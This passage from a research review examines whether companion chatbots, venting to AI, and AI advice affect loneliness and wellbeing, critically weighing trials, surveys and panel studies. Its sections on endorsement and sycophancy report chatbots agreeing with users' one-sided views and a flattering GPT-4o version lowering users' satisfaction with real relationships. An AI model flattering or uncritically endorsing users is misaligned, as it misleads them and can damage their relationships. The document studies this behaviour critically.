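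The comparison between the groups has two weaknesses. Heffner and colleagues randomized each person's conversation topics, but they do not describe randomly assigning people to chat or write. The chatbot group was also older (45 on average, against 37) and had a smaller share of women (43% against 62%). But adjusting for age, gender, education and depression did not remove the main pattern. People's first messages to the chatbot were also similar in length and tone to the journal entries, which suggests that the two groups approached the task similarly.

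The difference in timing is harder to dismiss. People who wrote about feeling depressed rated their happiness about a minute after recalling the memory, while people in the chatbot group had about five minutes to recover. This could make the chatbot look helpful, especially on negative topics, even if its replies did nothing. A fairer comparison would have people write for five minutes, or write for one minute and then wait for four.

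### Three weeks with Replika

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika, an AI companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle. Both groups had to spend at least ten minutes a day on their task and send in screenshots as proof. The trial lasted 21 days, long enough to measure more than a passing mood, and 155 people finished it.

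The Replika group did not differ significantly from the word-game group in loneliness or in social health, a score that covers friendships, family relationships and belonging. But with fewer than 80 people in each group at the end, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It is good evidence against a dramatic change in three weeks, but it could have missed a small one.

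The groups differed in one way during the study. After one week and again after two, people in the Replika group more often said they wanted someone to talk to, support or company at that moment. Their scores averaged about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with about 1.5 for people who played word games. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. The chats may have made people want company, which would be good if they then rang a friend, or may have reminded them of something they lacked. We can't tell which from the questions asked.

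Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities such as feelings or consciousness to nonhuman things. People who wanted company more at the start saw Replika as more human-like (a correlation of 0.40), but those who were lonelier did not. People who saw it as more human-like also thought it had affected their social lives more (0.52), usually for the better. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that anthropomorphism may be a key step in how chatbots affect human relationships.

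That conclusion goes further than the results allow. The researchers did not assign anyone to see Replika as human-like, and people who enjoy the app might rate it as both more human and more helpful. Anthropomorphism was also unrelated to scores on the social health questionnaire, so it predicted only how people judged Replika's effect on them. A similar but weaker correlation (0.33) appeared among people who played word games, although seeing a game like Wordle as human-like is unlikely to have changed their friendships.

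Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of the people who had played word games. Guingrich and Graziano also describe an earlier three-week study by Croes and Antheunis, in which participants talked to Mitsuku, an older chatbot, seven times. The participants felt less drawn to it over time and did not come to see it as a friend.

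In a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues, people who had social or emotional conversations with chatbots every day became more attached to them but not more dependent on them. So ordinary volunteers don't seem to become dependent on a chatbot within a few weeks, but people who download an app because they want a companion might react differently.

### Texting a student or a chatbot

UBC Psychology describes a study in which Li and colleagues compared a chatbot with another person rather than with word games. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student picked at random, and some texted "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote a single sentence about their day.

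Only the students who texted another person were less lonely afterwards. Those who texted Sam did no better on loneliness than those who journaled one sentence a day, but their mood was less negative after chatting than the journaling group's was after writing.

The amount of contact doesn't seem to explain the difference, because both texting groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day, according to *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026). A lack of empathy from the chatbot doesn't explain it either, because Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But the students expressed less empathy to Sam than to a fellow student. Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give care as well as receive it.

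This is plausible, but the researchers did not vary how much care students could give. A fellow student also offers things beyond the conversation, such as an invitation to a study group or a familiar face in a lecture. According to Petrova, the pairs had met briefly in person before they began texting, and a third of the students in that group exchanged contact details at the end. The trial therefore compared a chatbot with a possible new friend. That comparison is useful to a university deciding how to help new students, but it doesn't show why the human partner helped. Researchers could learn more by pairing students with strangers at a distant university whom they will never meet.

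Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement. Texting a person still reduced loneliness in the same population, so this can't be the only reason Sam didn't. However, with about a hundred people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit of the chatbot.

### Companionship among Character.AI users

Volunteers in these trials used a companion chatbot because researchers asked them to, whereas the 1,131 people in the 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues had chosen Character.AI themselves. Half of those surveyed had used it for more than a year.

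Zhang and colleagues identified companionship use in three ways. First, they asked people whether their main reason for using chatbots was companionship, entertainment, productivity or curiosity. Second, they used a language model to label people's descriptions of their relationship with their most-used chatbot. A description could have several labels, so somebody who wrote "friend and tool" counted as both a companionship user and a productivity user. Third, they analysed chat histories donated by 237 people. One language model summarised each session, a second classified the summary, and the researchers calculated the share of each person's sessions that involved companionship. Human reviewers agreed with the software more than 90% of the time.

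All three measures gave the same basic result. The table shows the difference in wellbeing, apparently in points on a seven-point scale, adjusted for how intensely people used chatbots.

| How the researchers identified companionship | Difference in wellbeing | Larger with intense use? | Larger with more self-disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason for use | −0.48 | Yes | Yes |
| Description of the relationship | −0.32 | No | Not significantly |
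| Share of donated sessions | −0.27 | Not significantly | No estimate |

The first two figures compare companionship users with everyone else, while the third appears to show the difference per standard deviation in the share of sessions. Because the measures agree, the result is less likely to come from the wording of one question. The donated chats are the weakest measure because people chose which conversations to share and had to install a browser extension to do so.

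Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the association was stronger when people used chatbots intensely or told them more about themselves. These two results mean different things, and both hold only for the first measure, which counted about 130 people as companionship users.

Among people who used chatbots mainly for reasons other than companionship, wellbeing was about 0.30 points higher for each additional standard deviation of intensity. Among companionship users, the figures imply almost no relationship between intensity and wellbeing (0.30 minus 0.31). The gap between the groups was wider at higher intensity because intense users with other purposes reported higher wellbeing, so the survey does not show that companionship users do worse with more intense use.

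Self-disclosure, or willingness to share personal thoughts and feelings, is more worrying. Among companionship users, people one standard deviation higher in self-disclosure had wellbeing about 0.30 points lower, while among other users, higher self-disclosure went with slightly higher wellbeing. But disclosure may not have caused the lower wellbeing, since people already in distress have more distress to disclose. Of the donated chats with high self-disclosure, 18% involved suicidal thoughts, and people with such thoughts probably had low wellbeing before they mentioned them to a chatbot.

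The size of the main gap also depends on what the researchers adjusted for. On the first measure, the gap was 0.48 points when they adjusted for intensity of use, but 0.22 points when they adjusted instead for people's number of close friends and relatives. Wellbeing was about 0.49 points higher for each standard deviation increase in close relationships. Much of the 0.48-point gap could therefore exist because people with few friends are more likely to seek company from a chatbot. But if chatbots had already led people to lose friends, adjusting for friends would hide part of the harm.

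### Types of companion users

Averages can hide the fact that some users do well and others do badly, so some researchers sort people into types. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) reanalysed a survey of 467 American and British adults who used AI for social purposes. Three-quarters of them used a general assistant such as ChatGPT as their companion. A statistical procedure grouped people with similar answers about how useful they found the AI, how enriching and close the relationship felt, whether the AI seemed to have feelings, and how far they saw it as part of themselves.

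Sahandi and Banks sorted people into five groups. The two extremes were an "intimate-bonded" group (6.5% of people) and an "objectified-utilitarian" group (8.3%), whose members treated the AI as an object. The bonded group was the least lonely, averaging 2.6 on a seven-point scale, and the objectifying group was the loneliest at 4.1. But group membership explained only 4% of the variation in loneliness, and the bonded group had only about 30 people.

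This seems to conflict with the lower wellbeing of companionship users on Character.AI, but the two studies compared different groups. Sahandi and Banks used a survey of people who were already using AI socially, and compared those with strong bonds to those with weak ones. Zhang and colleagues compared people who wanted companionship with people who mainly wanted something else. Lonely people might be more likely to try an AI companion, and those who find it satisfying might then feel less lonely than those who don't. People with good social lives may also describe all their relationships more warmly.

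Group membership explained far more of the variation (34%) in how much people felt that AI met their need for closeness and care. But some of that link was inevitable, because the researchers had partly defined the groups by how close people felt to the AI. They also mention a study by Liu and colleagues that used loneliness to sort companion users into seven groups, including "Lonely Moderate" and "Fulfilled Dependent". Differences in loneliness between those groups therefore can't show how companionship affects people.

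People who felt closest to their AI also rated its usefulness highest, at almost 7 out of 7. This suggests that companionship and instrumental use often go together, so comparing "companionship users" with "instrumental users" may exaggerate how separate they are. Even the people who felt closest were on average undecided about whether AI had feelings (3.9 out of 7), so people evidently don't need to believe a chatbot has feelings to grow close to it.

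### Replika users on Reddit

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for longer-term changes in the Reddit posts of people who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep". They compared what 1,984 of these people posted in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. For comparison, they matched these users to people with similar earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress who posted about general chatbots, about voice assistants, or about neither.

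Software that looked for expressions of loneliness flagged more posts by Replika users afterwards, relative to each of the three comparison groups. Yuan and colleagues describe marked increases of 63% to 106%, but in the analysis that accounted for each group's earlier posts, the difference was only about half a percentage point, or roughly one more lonely post in every 200. Language about suicidal thoughts also increased relative to all three groups, which would be serious if Replika had caused it.

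The study is weak evidence that it was. A person's first post in a Replika forum doesn't mark when they started using Replika, and people may join a forum because something has gone wrong. For instance, Replika's removal of erotic role-play distressed many users. The researchers also collected people's entire Reddit histories, which presumably included their posts in the Replika forums. People probably mention loneliness more often once they start posting in a forum about AI companions, even if they feel no lonelier.

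The matching could also have created part of the difference. The paper's figures appear to show that lonely language hardly changed among Replika users but fell in the comparison groups. The researchers chose comparison users whose earlier posts showed signs of distress similar to those of Replika users. Some of these people had probably just had an unusually bad year and would tend to recover in the next one, regardless of how Replika affected its users.

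Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 companion app users, whose accounts suggest that effects may differ between people. One man rehearsed a conversation with a fictional character before having it with a friend. Another participant no longer saw the need for a circle of friends, saying, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." Interviews can't show how common either experience is, but an average across users wouldn't show either one.

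### Why the results differ

The length of the studies explains part of the disagreement. In Li's experiment, students had a less negative mood after talking to a chatbot, but after two weeks they were no less lonely than the journaling group. Feeling better after each conversation evidently doesn't have to make people less lonely over several weeks.

A chatbot's apparent effect also depends on what it is compared with. A chatbot looked better for happiness than a minute of writing alone, no different for loneliness from word games or a one-sentence journal, and worse than a fellow student. In an article by the Association for Psychological Science, Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on Li's experiment, compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if nothing else is available, but not as a replacement for proper food. A chatbot could be an improvement for Owen at two in the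 morning if he would otherwise lie awake, but it may be a worse choice at seven in the evening if he would otherwise call his brother.

The French experiment by Fréget, Reshef and Senik found that daily personal conversations with AI made people lonelier, which is harder to reconcile with the two smaller trials. It was far larger, so it could detect effects too small for the other trials to detect. People in its comparison group could also spend the time as they liked, including with friends, whereas everyone in the smaller trials had a daily task.

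Self-selection is the main problem in the survey of Character.AI users. The trials avoid it, but they can't show how much of the survey's wellbeing gap it explains, because their participants used a companion for weeks instead of months or years, and most hadn't sought one out. The survey also questioned people only once, so it can't show whether low wellbeing or companionship use came first. Researchers need to follow the same people over time to find that out.

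The trials also provide little evidence about people who have almost nobody else to talk to. Dunn notes that students have many chances to meet others, and thinks companions could be more valuable for isolated people, such as some elderly adults. Guingrich and Graziano compared 31 more vulnerable Replika users with 47 others and found no significant difference in how strongly they felt the chatbot had affected their social lives, but these groups were very small.

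In the Character.AI survey, the association between companionship use and wellbeing was not significantly less negative for people with few close relationships, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. A better test would randomly offer isolated older people a companion chatbot, regular phone calls from a volunteer, or neither, and measure their loneliness after six months.

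## Venting and problem-solving with a chatbot

After a bad day, Owen can tell a chatbot how awful it was, or he can ask it what to do about it. In the trials that assigned personal topics, participants could do either. If venting is bad for people and problem-solving is good for them, those trials may have averaged the two effects together. Psychologists began testing similar ideas long before ChatGPT by having people talk to friends or experimenters.

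### Venting between people

In the 1890s, Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud argued that patients could heal by releasing painful emotions, a process psychologists call catharsis. Most people still seem to believe something similar. *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) cites research in which an overwhelming majority of the Europeans and Asians surveyed thought that talking about an upsetting experience makes it less upsetting.

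The evidence on anger contradicts the idea of catharsis, which holds that anger is a pressure people have to let out. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (2024) pools 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Calming activities, such as deep breathing and meditation, reduced anger and aggression by an average of 0.63 standard deviations. Activities that get people worked up, such as hitting a punchbag or jogging, made almost no difference (0.02). Typing to a chatbot isn't much like hitting a punchbag, so these figures apply to Owen only indirectly.

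Studies of talking have found little support for catharsis either. Nils and Rimé describe a comparison in which emotional events that people had shared with others still affected them about as much as events they had kept secret. That comparison could hide a benefit, because people talk more about the events that upset them most. In experiments, though, people who talked about an upsetting event from their past did not recover better than people who talked about something unemotional. They did rate the conversation as more beneficial, which is a reason to be careful with studies that ask people whether a chatbot helped them.

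### Comfort and reframing

The Belgian psychologist Bernard Rimé explains these results by distinguishing relief from recovery. In his account, an event keeps upsetting people as long as they interpret it the same way. If Owen believes that his ex left because he is boring, each retelling brings back the feeling along with the belief. A comforting listener can ease his distress, but the relief fades within hours and he will want to talk again. To recover, he has to change how he sees the breakup (reappraisal) or let go of the plans it ended.

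Nils and Rimé tested this with 89 people, who watched a distressing film and then discussed it with a friend or relative. The researchers had told each listener to be either comforting or neutral, and either to suggest a more positive way of seeing the film or to offer no opinion. Two days later, the participants watched the film again. Only those whose listener had suggested another perspective showed signs of emotional recovery. Participants with comforting listeners felt closer to them, felt less lonely and had the impression of feeling better.

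The experiment had only about 22 people for each combination of instructions, and people can probably change their minds about a film more easily than about their own breakup. A similar experiment in 2004 had a compatible result. People recovered better when their listener challenged their view of a film, but not when the listener supported it. However, Nils and Rimé also mention two earlier film experiments in which people seemed to benefit from talking without this kind of challenge. Together, the studies suggest that comfort alone is often not enough for recovery, but they don't suggest that it does harm.

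Research on co-rumination, or going over problems with friends at length, raises the possibility that venting can do harm. In a survey of 608 schoolchildren published by the psychologist Amanda Rose in 2002, those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Children with more problems have more to discuss, so the survey doesn't show that the conversations caused their symptoms. In later research with adolescents, dwelling together on how bad things were predicted more depressive symptoms among girls, while talking to understand a problem predicted fewer.

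A chatbot could make co-rumination easier. If someone told a friend the same story every night, the friend would eventually change the subject or ask what they planned to do, but a chatbot may still respond patiently the thirtieth time.

### Venting to a chatbot

Venting to a chatbot is attractive partly because it feels less risky. Shi and colleagues asked 1,894 people what they would expect from sharing a recent emotional experience with a person or an AI. Participants expected more emotional support from a person, but also more judgment. They thought an AI would keep the conversation more confidential, and expected equally good advice from both. Expectations about support and judgment best predicted which partner people chose.

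In *AI as your ally*, Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025) had 150 people vent once to a chatbot and once in a journal, a week apart and in varying order. Venting to the chatbot reduced anger, frustration and fear more than journaling did. PsyPost's *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests* adds that it did no better than journaling at reducing sadness, perhaps because people had mostly recalled intense experiences such as arguments. Venting to the chatbot also didn't significantly reduce loneliness or increase people's sense of having support.

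Each person vented both to the chatbot and in a journal, so differences between groups of people can't explain the result. But the experiment compares two ways of venting, so it can't show whether venting itself helps. The chatbot's replies might also have contained comfort, advice or a new perspective, any of which could explain the drop in anger.

Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional support through AI*, tested whether it matters who people think is listening. They randomly assigned 279 people to vent either to an AI or to someone they believed was human. A chatbot wrote the replies for both groups, and the researchers lightly edited the "human" ones to make them more convincing. Stress and loneliness fell and perceived support rose about equally in both groups.

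The two experiments may seem to disagree about loneliness because they made different comparisons. In 2025, Hu and colleagues compared a chatbot with a journal. The 2026 experiment found that loneliness fell from before to after venting, but it had no group that did something else. People may feel less lonely after expressing themselves in any way, or just after a few minutes. With about 140 people per group, the 2026 experiment could also have missed a difference of up to a third of a standard deviation between people who believed they were venting to a human and those who believed they were venting to an AI.

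### Reappraisal with a chatbot

Language models are good at suggesting new ways to see a situation, or reappraisals. In *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*, Li, Herderich and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people they had trained in reappraisal. GPT-4's reappraisals got better ratings, including from people whose own experiences were being reframed in real time. Paying the humans for better answers made them spend longer on the task but didn't close the gap. People rated reappraisals as less effective when they knew an AI had written them, though they still preferred GPT-4's.

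If comfort brings relief and reappraisal brings recovery, a chatbot might help most by offering both. In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih tested this with 1,208 American workers, who each described a recent incident at work that had angered them. They then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with GPT-4o, which suggested other ways to see the incident. For half of them, it also named their emotion, called it understandable and claimed to share it. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought they were talking to "Emily Carter", an invented expert with a fake LinkedIn profile.

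| Supposed partner | Reappraisal only | Reappraisal and validation |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −0.92 | −1.18 |
| Human expert | −1.24 | −1.49 |

The table shows the average change in anger on a seven-point scale. Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, validation added about a quarter of a point to this change, or 0.18 standard deviations. This suggests that comfort and reappraisal can work together, whereas critics of chatbots sometimes treat warmth itself as the problem. But the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.49 points, and validation did not significantly improve a broader measure of negative feelings.

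The apparent advantage of a human partner is less reliable. Li and Shih excluded 87 people, roughly one in eight of those assigned to Emily Carter, because they didn't believe she was human. They had no reason to exclude sceptical people from the AI groups, so the remaining "human" groups may have been more trusting, and trusting people might calm down more easily whoever they talk to.

Everyone in the experiment received reappraisal, so it can't show whether venting alone would have calmed them as much. The experiment also ended right after the conversation, too early to test Rimé's distinction between relief and recovery.

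A longer trial studied people in Owen's position. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 254 British and American adults who had been through a breakup to either a single session of about 20 minutes with a chatbot called overit or questionnaires only. The chatbot first asked what had happened and looked for a belief that might be keeping the person upset, such as "I'll never find love again". It then asked about the evidence for and against that belief, suggested other explanations and helped the person put into words what had changed.

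A language model instructed both to comfort people and to challenge them tends to slip into agreeing with them. To counter this, overit used one call to Claude to write each reply and another to check the conversation's progress. The chatbot could not suggest other explanations until the second call confirmed that the person had expressed a limiting belief.

After a week, distress about the breakup had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the control group. Menzel and colleagues report an effect size of 0.70, but they divided the difference between the groups by the spread of the changes in distress. Measured against the spread of distress scores at the start, the difference was about half a standard deviation, which is still large for 20 minutes. After about a month, the reductions were 9.8 and 7.3 points. The gap narrowed mainly because the control group caught up, although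 not exactly the same people answered each time. The chatbot may therefore have sped up a recovery that was already under way.

A third of participants did not answer the one-week questionnaire, although dropout was similar in both groups. The bigger problem is that the control group had no conversation, so Owen might benefit as much from venting to a sympathetic chatbot for 20 minutes, or from expecting an app to help. Participants had broken up 18 months earlier on average, and nearly a third were in a new relationship, so the result may not apply to the first week after a breakup.

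### Following a chatbot's advice

Problem-solving, unlike reappraisal, changes what Owen does about a problem rather than how he sees it. With chatbots, it usually means asking for advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of this. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, recruited 2,302 people to represent the British population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% came back two to three weeks later.

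By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. GPT-4o also gives advice about hobbies, and 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed it. Even when software had rated the advice as high-stakes, more than 60% of people said they followed it. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have wanted to seem cooperative.

The advice did not make people feel better than chatting about hobbies did. Immediately afterwards, those who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on a combined wellbeing measure, apparently in units close to a standard deviation. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Symptoms of depression or anxiety had become clinically relevant for about 6 to 8% of people in every group. These results fit the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which people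 who discussed emotional topics did slightly worse than those who discussed politics.

People who followed the advice reported larger gains in wellbeing than people who didn't. But this was just as true in the hobby group, so solving a personal problem is unlikely to explain the difference. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

Poor advice doesn't seem to explain the missing benefit. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked language models' answers above the most popular answers on Reddit, including for effectiveness and warmth. It is also unclear whether more practical advice would help. According to the University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026), specific, actionable suggestions improve the quality of support from both humans and AI. But when Luettgau and colleagues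 told GPT-4o to give some participants more actionable advice, it made no difference to their wellbeing. This was a weak test, because the instruction only slightly increased the number of suggestions.

The different comparison groups probably help explain why one session helped with a breakup but one session of advice had no lasting benefit. A pleasant chat about hobbies is harder to beat than a questionnaire. The outcomes were also different, because Menzel and colleagues measured distress about the breakup itself, whereas Luettgau and colleagues measured general wellbeing. If Owen stops thinking that he is unlovable but still hates his job and sleeps badly, only his score for breakup distress will change much.

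No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to vent or to solve problems with a chatbot over several weeks. The trial of advice comes closest, but it involved one conversation and had no venting group. Researchers could give the same chatbot to people with a current problem, then ask some to describe how they feel each evening and others to end each conversation with one thing to try. They should measure distress about the problem as well as loneliness, and check whether participants also discussed the problem with a friend.

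### One complaint, three replies

The effect of complaining to a chatbot may depend as much on its reply as on what the user wanted. Suppose Owen types, "My brother cancelled dinner again. He obviously doesn't care that I'm on my own now." The chatbot could soothe him, suggest another interpretation of the cancellation (reframing), or agree that his brother doesn't care (endorsing).

| Type of reply | Example |
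|---|---|
| Soothing | "I'm sorry. You were looking forward to that, and anyone would feel let down." |
| Reframing | "Could something else be going on? With a new baby at home, he may be cancelling on everybody." |
| Endorsing | "He doesn't care, and it's time you accepted that." |

Owen's message contains a fact (his brother cancelled) and a guess (his brother doesn't care). The soothing reply accepts Owen's feeling and doesn't address the guess. The reframing reply suggests another explanation, and the endorsing reply treats the guess as established, though the chatbot has heard only one side. None of the replies tells Owen what to do, but he is more likely to ring his brother and suggest another evening if he thinks his brother is exhausted than if he thinks his brother doesn't want him around.

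Endorsement is easy to spot in the table because the example is blunt. A chatbot could also assume that Owen is right about his brother in a reply that sounds like comfort: "You've been so patient. It must hurt to keep making an effort for someone who won't make one for you."

Chatbots are sometimes right to endorse a user's interpretation. If Owen's brother had said he was sick of hearing about the breakup, looking for kinder explanations would waste Owen's time. Reframing can also be dangerous, for example if a chatbot tells someone whose partner hits them that the partner has been under stress. A good reply depends on facts that users may leave out, so asking a question is often better than agreeing or disagreeing.

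### How GPT-5.6 responds to venting

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) measured how often each type of response occurs. They collected 2,991 posts from Reddit forums for venting and for advice, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. They removed posts containing words such as "venting" or "advice", so the model had to infer what the writer wanted. Two other language models rated almost 9,000 replies for nine behaviours, three of each type.

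Soothing behaviours were the most common, each appearing in 80 to 93% of GPT-5.6's replies. Each reframing behaviour appeared in 68 to 85%, and each endorsing behaviour in 19 to 40%. GPT-5.6 therefore usually offered another perspective, even to people who were venting on the internet. This is better than one would expect from descriptions of chatbots as flatterers.

Replies to venting contained more soothing (by 0.58 standard deviations) and more endorsement (by 0.31) than replies to requests for advice. The difference in endorsement shrank to 0.23 when Chi and colleagues adjusted for the length, topic and negativity of the posts and for whether they involved a conflict. The two kinds of post came mostly from different people, so something else about the writers or their situations might explain the remaining difference. For example, people who vent use more all-or-nothing language and may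 present the other person's guilt as beyond doubt.

The researchers also had GPT-5.6 reply as a friend and as a therapist, and both roles increased soothing compared with replies written without special instructions. The friend role also increased endorsement (0.21) and slightly reduced reframing (0.08), while the therapist role increased reframing (0.22) and slightly reduced endorsement (0.10). The gap in endorsement between the two roles was wider for venting. Every post received all three replies, so differences between posts can't explain these results. They suggest that a companion app that plays a friend may endorse more than a general assistant would, especially when users vent.

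Most people would find this hard to notice. Chi and colleagues showed some of the replies to 94 American adults and compared their ratings with those of two clinically trained raters. When both trained raters agreed that a reply contained a form of endorsement, a majority of the ordinary raters spotted it in only 18 of 30 cases. With so few cases, the true share could be from 42% to 75%. The trained raters also often disagreed with each other about endorsement, so a lack of training doesn't fully explain the difficulty.

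Ordinary raters also found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). A company that relied on such ratings would have little reason to prefer the version that endorsed less. But these raters read replies written to strangers. Owen knows his brother, which might help him notice endorsement, but he also wants to be right, which might make it harder to notice.

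The analysis covers only the first reply to each post, and nobody measured how the replies made people feel, so it can't show whether endorsement builds up over a long conversation or does any harm.

### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) randomly varied how much a chatbot agreed with its users. For three weeks, 1,364 American adults either discussed personal topics with one of three versions of GPT-4o or used no chatbot for the study. One version affirmed users' views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The chatbot users had 12 conversations, usually about a questionable decision, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these topics because agreeing with users could do real harm.

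At the end of the study, people with the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one. The averages were 5.51 and 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The average would fall by about the same amount if one person in five scored a full point lower. The sycophantic group did not spend significantly less time with others, and their mood was no different.

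The sycophantic chatbot made people feel almost as understood as the people in their lives did, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this comparison made human company seem less satisfying. This is plausible and resembles the upward comparison in social media research, except that people compare their friends with a chatbot instead of comparing themselves with their friends. But the researchers assigned only the chatbot's style, not how understood people felt, so they can't rule out other explanations. Agreement may instead have made people angrier with whoever they were complaining about, although in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person more.

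There are several reasons to be cautious about the trial's results. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to analyse social satisfaction, but only as an exploratory outcome. Two of their main outcomes, feeling understood by other people and intellectual humility, did not differ significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The difference in satisfaction was between users of two chatbots, so it doesn't show that people would have been better off without a chatbot. The neutral version was also unusually reserved, because the researchers removed any affirming language from its replies in a second step. Most commercial chatbots are probably somewhere between the sycophantic and neutral versions.

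A shorter experiment may show how displacement could begin. After one conversation about a personal situation, people who had used the sycophantic version felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough (0.26 standard deviations) and expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand would take more effort (0.18). If Owen feels this way one evening, he may not bother to ring his brother. Over three weeks, though, these feelings did not lead people to spend less time with others.

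Warnings may not be enough to put users off a sycophantic chatbot. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic version. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, not that its advice was more useful.

If venting to a chatbot harms people's social lives because chatbots respond by agreeing, the effect is probably small. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a chatbot instructed to agree with one whose affirming language they had removed, and satisfaction differed by 0.20 standard deviations. Replies to venting and replies to requests for advice probably differ much less in endorsement than those two chatbots did. The resulting difference in satisfaction should therefore be well below 0.20, unless small amounts of endorsement do disproportionate harm. It could be larger for people who vent every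 night to a character designed to act as their friend, but none of these trials followed such people.

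## Year-long surveys of chatbot users

The chatbot trials described so far lasted five weeks at most, so they can't show what happens to people who confide in a chatbot for months. Panel surveys can follow people for longer and give some information about whether chatbot use or loneliness came first.

Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, assessed 22 empirical studies of chatbot dependence and related topics. Yan rated 16 of them as weak evidence about the direction of causation, six as moderate and none as strong.

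### How a panel survey tests direction

Suppose researchers ask a thousand people about their chatbot use and their loneliness in March, and ask them again in September. They can then estimate two equations:

September loneliness = a × March loneliness + b × March use

September use = c × March use + d × March loneliness

Each letter is a slope. If b is above zero, people who used chatbots more in March were lonelier in September than others who had been equally lonely in March. If d is above zero, people who were lonelier in March went on to use chatbots more than others who had started with the same amount of use. Both slopes can be above zero. Without March loneliness in the first equation, b would be above zero simply because lonely people use chatbots more and tend to stay lonely.

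This adjustment is never complete, because one set of answers can't fully capture how lonely someone usually is. Owen, a heavy chatbot user, might be lonely most of the year but fill in the March survey after a good weekend. By September he is as lonely as usual, so the data show an increase in his loneliness.

This can produce a convincing but false result. Suppose chatbots have no effect, everyone's usual loneliness stays the same, and use correlates at 0.2 with usual loneliness. If people's answers in March and September correlate at 0.9, b will be about 0.02. If the questionnaire is noisier and the answers correlate at only 0.6, b will be about 0.06, as large as some of the slopes researchers report.

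Asking several questions about loneliness reduces the problem. Surveying people three or more times also helps, because researchers can then compare each person with their own average. Two rounds aren't enough to separate a person's usual level from a passing change.

Panel surveys also usually start after people have begun using chatbots. If Character.AI made someone lonelier in the first month and the first survey came a year later, the researchers would control for that extra loneliness as part of the person's baseline and not count it as an effect of the chatbot.

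### Four surveys in twelve months

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Folk and Dunn, tested the relationship in both directions. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 adults answered at least one of four surveys, spaced four months apart. Half lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia.

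In each survey, Folk and Dunn asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months and how emotionally isolated they had felt over the same period. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use each time. People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social use in the next. Increases in social use also tended to be followed by increases in isolation four months later. The time order is fairly clear because, for instance, the use reported in the second survey came before the period covered by the third.

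With the broader measure of social connection, low connection predicted later chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection. Dunn's explanation, in an interview with the Association for Psychological Science, is that social connection is more stable and closer to a person's self-image, so a few months of chatbot use wouldn't be expected to change it much.

That may be right, but noise in the measures could produce the same pattern. Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question, which is probably noisier than a broader questionnaire. Adjusting for earlier answers would then remove less of the loneliness people already had, and chatbot use could appear to predict isolation but not connection, even if it affected neither. Researchers could test this by asking five or six questions about emotional isolation instead of one.

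The two findings on isolation together suggest a vicious circle, in which lonely people turn to chatbots and become lonelier. How much this matters depends on how strongly isolation and chatbot use affect each other. To take invented numbers, if an increase of one standard deviation in isolation raised chatbot use by 0.1 standard deviations, and an increase of one standard deviation in use raised isolation by the same amount, one trip round the circle would add only 0.01 standard deviations of isolation. Isolation and chatbot use could therefore reinforce each other without isolation growing much.

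Folk and Dunn conclude that loneliness may lead people to use chatbots and that this use may make them lonelier over time. They call their analyses exploratory, so the results need to be confirmed in new data. Their results better support the idea that loneliness leads to chatbot use, because both measures of loneliness predicted later use.

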